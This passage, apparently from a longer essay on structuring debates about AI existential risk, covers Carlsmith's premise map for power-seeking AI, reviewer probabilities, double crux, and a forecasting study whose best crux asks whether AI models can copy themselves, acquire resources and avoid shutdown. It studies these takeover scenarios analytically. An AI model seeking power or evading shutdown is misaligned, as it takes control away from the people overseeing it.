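A restatement can also assume the answer. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, only to make them until something worthier came along. On that definition, nothing an AI did could count as abandoning its final goal for a better one. Häggström admits that his answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he's defending.

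The other side can do the same thing with "moral judgement". According to a view called moral internalism, anybody who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of philosophers who specialise in metaethics accepted or leaned towards this view. If it is true, it seems that a superintelligence that knew right from wrong would want to do right. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI system says "killing is wrong" and then kills everybody, an internalist will say that its judgement wasn't sincere, but this doesn't prevent the deaths. A good way to catch definitions like these is to ask what the system would have to do to prove the claim false. If nothing it did could prove that, the claim is only about how somebody has decided to use a word.

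Finally, two people can agree on precise terms that nobody else adopts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, split the orthogonality thesis into two versions. Under the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak version requires only that more or less any such combination be compatible in at least one environment. The distinction is useful because an AI that changes its goal under threat is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one.

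But when Häggström answered Müller and Cannon a year later, he defended "the orthogonality thesis", and so did Dung in 2024. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* divides the thesis differently, by separating what is possible from what is likely, so a newcomer who reads "the weak orthogonality thesis" could reasonably take it in either sense. Two people arguing in private can use any labels they like, but if they expect others to read the argument, they'd do better to write "an AI could have almost any goal" or "an AI would probably have a harmful goal" each time. These phrases are slightly longer, but readers don't need a glossary to understand them.

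## Writing out the premises

An argument can use plain words and still leave out claims it needs. Restated without the word "intelligence", the argument that Müller and Cannon attacked shows only that a catastrophe is possible. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely must also believe that people will build such a system, that its designers will get its goals wrong, and that nobody will stop it in time. A premise map is a list or diagram of the claims an argument needs and how they support one another, sometimes with a probability for each.

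To build one, start with the conclusion, in a sentence definite enough to turn out false. Dai's post on economies of scale makes good practice, because Ngo's four objections show what it left unsaid. Dai's conclusion was roughly that competition will push countries to put most of their economies under AGIs that all serve the same values. Next, add each claim the conclusion needs. Turning Ngo's objections around supplies most of them:

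1. AGIs with the same values can work together much more cheaply than people can.
2. Those savings matter more than differences in intelligence between AGIs.
3. People will trust the AGIs enough to hand over their resources.
4. People will accept whoever the AGIs answer to.
5. Countries that refuse will lose out to countries that don't.

The next step is to deny each claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. The claim that countries lose something by refusing has to stay, because without it competition wouldn't push anybody. "AGI will arrive suddenly" doesn't belong on the list, because competition could push just as hard after a slow arrival. Denying a claim can also reveal another way to reach the conclusion. Ngo thought economic competition might be weak once everybody was rich, but that military competition might not be. The last claim should therefore mention both kinds,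 or a critic will refute one and think the whole argument has been refuted.

The next step is to mark which claims depend on others. People are more likely to trust the AGIs with everything if they accept whoever controls them, so evidence about one of these claims is evidence about the other. The last step is for the other person to check the list before anybody defends it. This list is only a guess at what Dai meant, and he might reject half of it.

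### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much longer premise map, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asks whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

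He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied:

| Short name | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
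| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. Incentives might turn out weak if collections of specialised systems, none of which plans much, can do most of the work. On alignment difficulty, he expects it would be very hard to make a system safe in every possible situation, but the system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can test it and limit what it can do. He gives disempowerment only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than losing control of the world.

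He doesn't claim much accuracy. When he put in low and high estimates for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also found gaps in the list by denying his own premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats 5 per cent as a lower bound and would add a point or two.

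In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. Replying to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said he was thinking of revising the disempowerment figure, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may well be one that loses control altogether. If that figure alone went from 40 to 80 per cent, the product of the premises' probabilities would be 10.3 per cent.

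### Where the reviewers part company

Open Philanthropy sent the draft to reviewers with a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that asked for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible". It published twelve of the reviews. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. This table gives all figures as percentages and leaves out one anonymous reviewer, who mostly gave upper and lower limits.

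| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
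| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2 per cent, but they disagree about nearly every premise behind that figure. Wallace doubts that anybody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thinks a very costly failure would be almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer is confident that people will be able to build them by then, and expects early warnings to prevent the worst failures. If they had compared only their final answers, they would have thought they agreed. But if Wallace adopted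 the engineer's figure for timelines, his estimate would rise to about 15 per cent.

Lifland's estimate of AI risk is six times Carlsmith's, but they give the same figures for timelines and catastrophe, so they could skip a long argument about when AGI will arrive. Most of the gap comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where Lifland's figures are about double.

Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be possible and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. He still puts the overall risk at one in five million, mainly because he gives alignment difficulty one chance in a thousand and disempowerment one in two hundred. In his review he asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, which gives his opponents a specific claim to defend. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the mathematical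 results that are supposed to supply that argument.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their 40 per cent estimate for catastrophe is partly an ethical judgement about what a good future requires, so Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to them on it. He wrote that their arguments hadn't changed his view much, though the project had made him somewhat more sceptical of it. Writing out the premises showed both sides where they disagreed but didn't resolve the disagreement.

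People used words differently even when the words had been carefully defined. Soares said he would substitute his own idea of "AI systems worth worrying about" for APS systems, and warned that some of the disagreement might come from that. Garfinkel, Lifland and Thorstad wanted more clarity about planning or strategic awareness, and one superforecaster gave two sets of figures for two definitions of strategic awareness. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that a narrow definition of risk from misaligned AI lowers the estimate by moving some of the danger into another category. Lifland's estimate of 30 per cent, for instance, rose to 35 to 40 per cent when he counted every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

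### Do long lists make disaster look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a type of mistake he saw in forecasts. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance of surviving each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's method has the same fault, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step something near 50 per cent. At 50 per cent each, six steps multiply to 1.6 per cent and three to 12.5 per cent, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two. Soares also tested the method on himself, and his quick estimates came to 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent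 with six.

The number of premises is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states the basic argument in four steps. Carlsmith raised the problem in his own report that the number of premises might affect the result, and he added a version with three, which he rated at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These multiply to about 5 per cent, as his six premises did. But he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and had got used to thinking in six steps, so the match is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

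Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies handle AI badly. If they do, each of six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise on its own therefore has a 50 per cent chance. Someone who treats them as independent gets 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, for the chance that all six are true. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27 per cent, 17 times as high.

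The error comes from not updating enough on the earlier premises. If the first premise is true, the world is probably one that handles AI badly. The second should then get 82 per cent and, if it is also true, the third should get 89, rather than 50 each time.

Dependence between premises can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and companies release a risky system 20 per cent of the time if it's hard and 80 per cent if it's easy, because difficulty makes them careful. The overall chance of a release is then also 50 per cent, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent for the chance that alignment is hard and companies release a risky system. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent.

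In his notes on Soares's review, Carlsmith answers that some claims do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Stating this as a single premise would hide how unlikely it is. If one factor makes several premises true together, he says, it should become a premise itself. In the example with six premises, adding "governments and companies handle AI badly" at 50 per cent would let us give each of the others 90 per cent, and the product would be about 27 per cent, as it should be. He suggests that Trump's skill as a campaigner could have been such a factor in Silver's forecast.

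That answers the general objection, but Soares has a more specific one. On Carlsmith's list, disaster requires six things to go wrong, so any one of them going right is enough for survival. Soares wrote a list in which survival requires three things to go right: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are good at it. Somebody trying to sound moderate might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent (Soares says these aren't his own numbers). The chance of survival would then be 22.5 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent on Carlsmith's list.

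Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Supposing each one false in turn supports him, since even researchers who are mediocre at alignment, for example, might solve an easy version of the problem. But he admits that catastrophe could also happen without every condition on his own list, so multiplying the probabilities on either list doesn't give the chance of survival. Ngo and Dai's disagreement about the burden of proof recurs here as a choice between listing the requirements for survival and listing those for catastrophe.

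A quick check is to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly before multiplying the premises, and then compare the two figures. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. Either he sees many routes to disaster outside the list, or he thinks his figures for the premises are too low, and a critic could ask him which. The superforecasters' overall figure of 1 per cent is also higher than the 0.2 per cent their premises multiply to, but this doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Those figures are all group medians, and the medians for the premises don't have to multiply to the median for the conclusion, even if every individual's figures do.

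### Lists, diagrams and models

A numbered list suits an argument in which every premise is necessary. It takes little time to write, and a critic can reply, "I reject the fourth premise." It works less well when one claim supports several conclusions. Dai's thirty arguments would look like thirty separate reasons on a list, even if they all rested on the same premise. In a diagram, that premise would appear once, with thirty arrows coming out of it.

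A probability model adds numbers to the diagram, so people can change one belief and see what happens to the conclusion. But somebody has to supply the numbers. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of answers, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024 unless the modeller makes simplifying assumptions.

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of this debate in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). It connects disputed claims, such as whether advanced AI will be agentic, to the scenarios and research plans that depend on them. They wanted to help researchers locate their disagreements, so they left out premises most people in the field accept, including the orthogonality thesis. Leaving these out keeps the diagram readable for two safety researchers but makes it much less useful to someone like Müller or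 Cannon, who rejects one of them.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built on this diagram. Its 2022 report describes a much larger model that covers questions such as how people might develop advanced AI, how quickly it would improve and how attempts to make it safe might fail. The model is in software that can take probability estimates, and a user can then trace how an answer to one question affects the risk.

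No published study seems to have tested whether either map shortened a dispute. Researchers could easily run such a test. They could give one of the maps to half of the disagreeing pairs and an essay with the same content to the other half, then count how many exchanges each pair needs before they can state what they disagree about.

There is better evidence that mapping arguments improves an individual's reasoning. Simon Cullen and colleagues, in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), studied a 12-week university seminar in which students diagrammed the arguments in philosophy papers. The students' scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. Markers who didn't know which group each writer was in also rated the seminar students' essays higher. But the researchers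 didn't assign students to the groups at random, and the seminar included a lot of practice and weekly individual feedback, which may account for some of the gain. The study also doesn't show whether mapping would help two people who have never drawn a map and have an afternoon to argue.

### Using language models to find the premises

Making a map by hand takes a lot of reading, especially if the other side has never written its argument down. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to make maps from hundreds of episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. The study's latest version, from September 2026, covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

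Two models separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, and a third combined the summaries. The same three models then extracted each conclusion and its premises, including unstated premises that the argument seemed to need. For existential risk, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 82 per cent of the pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together, and searched those pairs for premises that contradicted each other. If settling one contradiction would make another disappear, they counted only the first as a root of the disagreement.

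The podcast guests often talked about facts but seldom disagreed at root about them:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now or was in the past) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (what a word covers; by subtraction) | about 5% | about 4% |

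The original version of *Why They Disagree* had four types of premise (definitional, factual, causal and moral) and found that the main split on existential risk was over causal ones. Optimists tended to see AI as something people design, and pessimists as something whose behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned. In the new version, causal premises are still the most common root of disagreement about existential risk, but forecasts, now a separate type, account for a quarter of the root disagreements in that debate and nearly half of those about jobs. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in the debate about AI companions, though the sample was too small to be sure.

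One comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. The models found seven contradictions and traced them to three underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop bad ones before the damage became permanent, and whether our record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when we get no second chance. Two people who started with those questions would spend less time arguing over whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine.

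However, LeCun concluded that the risks are exaggerated and that gradual development can manage them, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee safety permanently. One person could believe both, just as people fly even though nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail. LeCun seems to use "safe" to mean "safe enough", while Yampolskiy uses it to mean "free of fatal errors for ever". The models recorded a causal disagreement about whether gradual improvement can guarantee lasting safety, but at least part of it looks verbal. If they often made this mistake, the true share of disagreements over definitions could be well above 4 per cent.

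Nobody checked that part of the process by hand on a large sample. Two doctoral students compared extracted arguments with the summaries they came from, and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This suggests the extraction was accurate, but the students' check didn't test whether the summaries were faithful to the podcast or whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. The students had also reviewed an earlier version on the same thirty summaries, so the improvement might be smaller on new material.

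The models' results didn't always match either. For existential risk, the first two models both found the contradiction that ended up in the results 74 per cent of the time, and they placed it in exactly the same premises 60 per cent of the time. The guests also weren't answering each other, so neither could say "that isn't what I meant". Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real conversation could remove some disagreements and create others.

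The study can still help people check their own maps. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one unstated premise. By the models' count, speakers left unstated about 40 per cent of value judgements and definitions and a third of causal claims, but only 9 per cent of facts and 5 per cent of forecasts. An author who has listed ten facts and no value judgements has probably missed something. A language model can suggest what is missing, and the other person in the disagreement should then check the suggestion.

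### How much to write before inviting objections

Ben Garfinkel, the reviewer who put the overall risk at 0.4 per cent, had complained in a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that the classic arguments relied on loosely defined ideas. He also thought people had written surprisingly little that examined the arguments in detail. Ngo made much the same complaint about Dai's posts.

Ngo wrote out his own argument first. *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) rests on four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the systems will end up controlling humanity's future. Ngo circulated a draft and later published much of the discussion about it. Somebody who disagreed could point to a particular passage, which nobody could do with most of Dai's thirty arguments.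 Carlsmith considered Ngo's report the closest existing analysis to his own.

We can't tell whether writing out the premises saved any exchanges, because nobody counted them, and people who comment on a long draft are probably more patient than the average forum user. But Garfinkel's objections to Carlsmith's report suggest that it helped. Although he still distrusted talk of an AI system's "objectives", he could now put the probability that alignment is difficult at 15 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 40, and say that it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power.

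Carlsmith still had to guess which premises readers would doubt. He concentrated on the middle four and wrote little about timelines and catastrophe. Reviewers' figures for timelines ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe was less than half of his. He explained at length why he expected strong incentives to build APS systems. Six of the eleven individual reviewers in the table, and the superforecasters as a group, gave figures for that premise within ten percentage points of his.

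If he had first asked readers to mark a single page of premises, he could have written at length only about the ones where their figures were far apart. Dai would have needed an evening to write a page like that for one of his posts, and Ngo could have marked it in a few minutes.

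## Finding the question whose answer would change minds

If Ngo had marked a page of Dai's premises, they might have found three on which their figures were far apart. They would still have had to choose one to argue about, and the one with the widest gap isn't always the best choice, because a person can lose an argument about a premise and keep the conclusion. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both.

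The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for finding a question whose answer would change minds. CFAR calls both the question and the procedure "double crux". Duncan Sabien wrote the chapter on the procedure in CFAR's handbook.

### Double crux, step by step

The procedure in Sabien's *Double Crux* has five steps, and the first is to find a disagreement. Suppose Alice thinks governments should require AI companies to submit their most powerful models to outside testers before release, and Bob thinks this would be a waste of time.

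Next, Alice and Bob make the disagreement specific. Sabien recommends defining the terms, choosing a test case and, where possible, arguing about actions instead of beliefs. In a story he repeats, Sherman Kent of the CIA discovered in the 1950s that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent by it. Alice and Bob's test case is whether the company that released last year's largest model should have had to wait a month while an outside team looked for dangerous abilities.

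In the third step, each person looks for their own cruxes and compares them with the other's. Bob says the rule would hurt small companies, but admits he would oppose it even if it didn't, so that isn't a crux. He would change his mind if outside testers often caught serious dangers that the company had missed. Alice says she would stop supporting the rule if they never did. She expects them to catch a lot and Bob expects them to catch very little, so they seem to have a double crux.

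Sabien calls the fourth step resonating. Each person imagines that the answer has gone against them and checks whether they would change their mind. Alice imagines outside teams testing twenty models and finding nothing new. She notices that she would still want the rule, because she expects companies to test less carefully as competition increases, so the claim was Bob's crux but not hers.

The last step is to repeat the process. They now ask whether competition makes companies' own testing worse, which somebody could investigate. Alice would drop the rule if it didn't. Bob doubts that it does, but agrees that if it did, outsiders would catch more and the rule would be worth having.

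In Sabien's view, two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true. This is a modest goal, but it requires both people to be honest about what would change their minds. Someone who is trying to win has a reason to hide the real crux among many supporting points, so that the other side wastes time on the rest.

Sabien uses a bag of marbles, 70 per cent black and 30 per cent white, to argue for assuming good faith. If you guess black for every marble drawn, you'll be right 70 per cent of the time. If you guess white 30 per cent of the time to match the proportions, you'll be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. So if most people argue honestly and you can't tell who doesn't, you make the fewest mistakes by assuming that everybody does. However, this counts every mistake equally, and trusting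 a dishonest opponent may do much more harm than doubting an honest one.

There is little evidence that the procedure works. Sabien writes that it has had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study". The CFAR post that introduced it in 2016 claims that even clumsy attempts seem to improve understanding and reduce conflict, but that is the opinion of the people who teach it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Double crux*, suspected that the crux itself helps little, and that people benefit mainly from having a goal other than winning. Researchers could test this by giving every pair the same advice about cooperating and asking only half the pairs to look for cruxes.

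Another commenter on Sabien's chapter described a group that used the method to discuss something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They looked for a testable belief by examining their own thinking when they should have opened a textbook. People who argue about AI without ever having trained a model can make the same mistake.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

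The fullest test of whether cruxes can settle an argument about AI risk began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

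When the institute published these results in July 2023, some commentators blamed the participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part in the tournament, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

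By then, the institute had run a follow-up in April and May 2023 that bears on both complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the test or inquiry meant to settle the matter. (Researchers have begun to use AI to help with such projects, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.) Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025.

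The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Everybody estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition leaves out the futures Dai feared most, in which humanity survives with corrupted values.

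The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that the researchers had worded more carefully.

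By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so whether they moved up or down depends on which average is used. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

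This is a poor result for so much work, but scientists in other fields often report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which a single probability can't show.

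### What a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent.

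Alice's two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average her current estimate of 20 per cent, or she would already have a reason to change it. If no system does this, her estimate must therefore fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7 per cent. So she has a 35 per cent chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65 per cent chance of moving down by 4.3, and the average size of her move is about 5.6 points.

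The researchers use logarithms instead of percentage points because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Their published figures match entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half.

| | Alice's estimate | Her uncertainty |
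|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.2173 |
| If a system copies itself and avoids shutdown | 28% | 0.2575 |
| If none does | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

Her average uncertainty after she learns the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so the question reduces it by an average of 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.2173. The question removes about 2 per cent of that, which is close to the score of the concerned group's best questions.

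A shocking event can have a low value of information if it is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. A sceptic might give catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance, and raise that tenfold, to 1 per cent, if evaluators found an AI system with these abilities. But if the sceptic gives the discovery only a 1 per cent chance, the average size of the change, whether or not the discovery is made, is about 0.02 percentage points. Arguing about how bad a red flag would be won't help much, since both sides may already agree that it would be terrible.

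### The best crux and the 5 per cent

One question did more than any other to bring the two groups together: by the end of 2030, will the evaluation group ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project conclude that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild"? The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question would reduce their disagreement most.

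One worked example compares two participants, under the false names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
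| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. They'll move closer only if evaluators don't find them, because Yael will become a little less worried while Blake stays near zero. To average over the two outcomes, the researchers combined the pair's probabilities for the crux into one, 22.2 per cent. They report an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5 per cent smaller than the current 22.7. A plain average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points, which is 4.5 per cent smaller. The figures probably differ because the researchers' measure of disagreement uses logarithms.

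Yael shouldn't expect even that much. With her probability for the crux, the average gap afterwards is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as when they started. With Blake's probability, it is 20.9 points. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the discovery is less likely than Yael does.

The same is true of any crux, as long as neither person's estimate overtakes the other's. If two people give a claim the same probability, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer to agreement, however important the claim is. That is a good reason to require, as Sabien does, that they disagree about the crux itself.

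Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a nearly perfect crux. Suppose one person gives AI a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and another gives it 40. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, to which they give 1 and 44 per cent. Finding out whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. Nobody in the study found a question like that, as these medians for some of the 2030 questions suggest:

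| Question | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
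| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The "if" columns give estimates of existential catastrophe. Medians in the same row can come from different people, so they don't have to fit together.)

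For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers (Ngo and Shah are two of the five) halved their estimates, the concerned group would worry far less, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. One of them, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure why he should change his view just because they changed theirs. On average, learning the answer to this question would move the two sides further apart.

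Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate if American growth rose to 4 per cent, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the US government made companies test AI systems before deploying them. Whether world economic growth would exceed 15 per cent by 2070 looked more promising, since the concerned group gave it a 43 per cent chance and the sceptics 2 per cent. But participants were almost evenly split over what such growth would mean. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI so useful would soon be dangerous. So two people could come to agree about growth and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

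The group medians may understate how successful the search was, because different people had different best questions. The median value of each person's own best question was 5 per cent of a crystal ball's for the concerned group and nearly 10 per cent for the sceptics. The researchers also never asked how people would react to several answers at once. Three cruxes worth 5 per cent each might close 15 per cent of a gap, or much less if they usually come true together.

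### What the wording left open

Even the best crux is vague in places. A model might "escape being switched off" by keeping spare copies that restart one another, or by breaking into guarded data centres, which is much harder. James, a sceptic, pointed out that evaluators could find all three abilities in a very weak form, and that people would probably respond by improving their safeguards.

The concerned group couldn't agree on whether the discovery should raise or lower their estimates. Xander would have added 10 points because it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe would have worried slightly less because it would mean evaluators were good enough to notice. Riley couldn't tell how the two effects would balance. This is probably why the group's median estimate stays at 25 per cent if the answer is yes.

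Questions about instrumental convergence did worse. Both groups had called it important, but the median participant in each group would not react to four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. Ume thought such demonstrations weren't very hard to produce. Wesley complained that his forecast depended so much on who was judging that it was almost meaningless.

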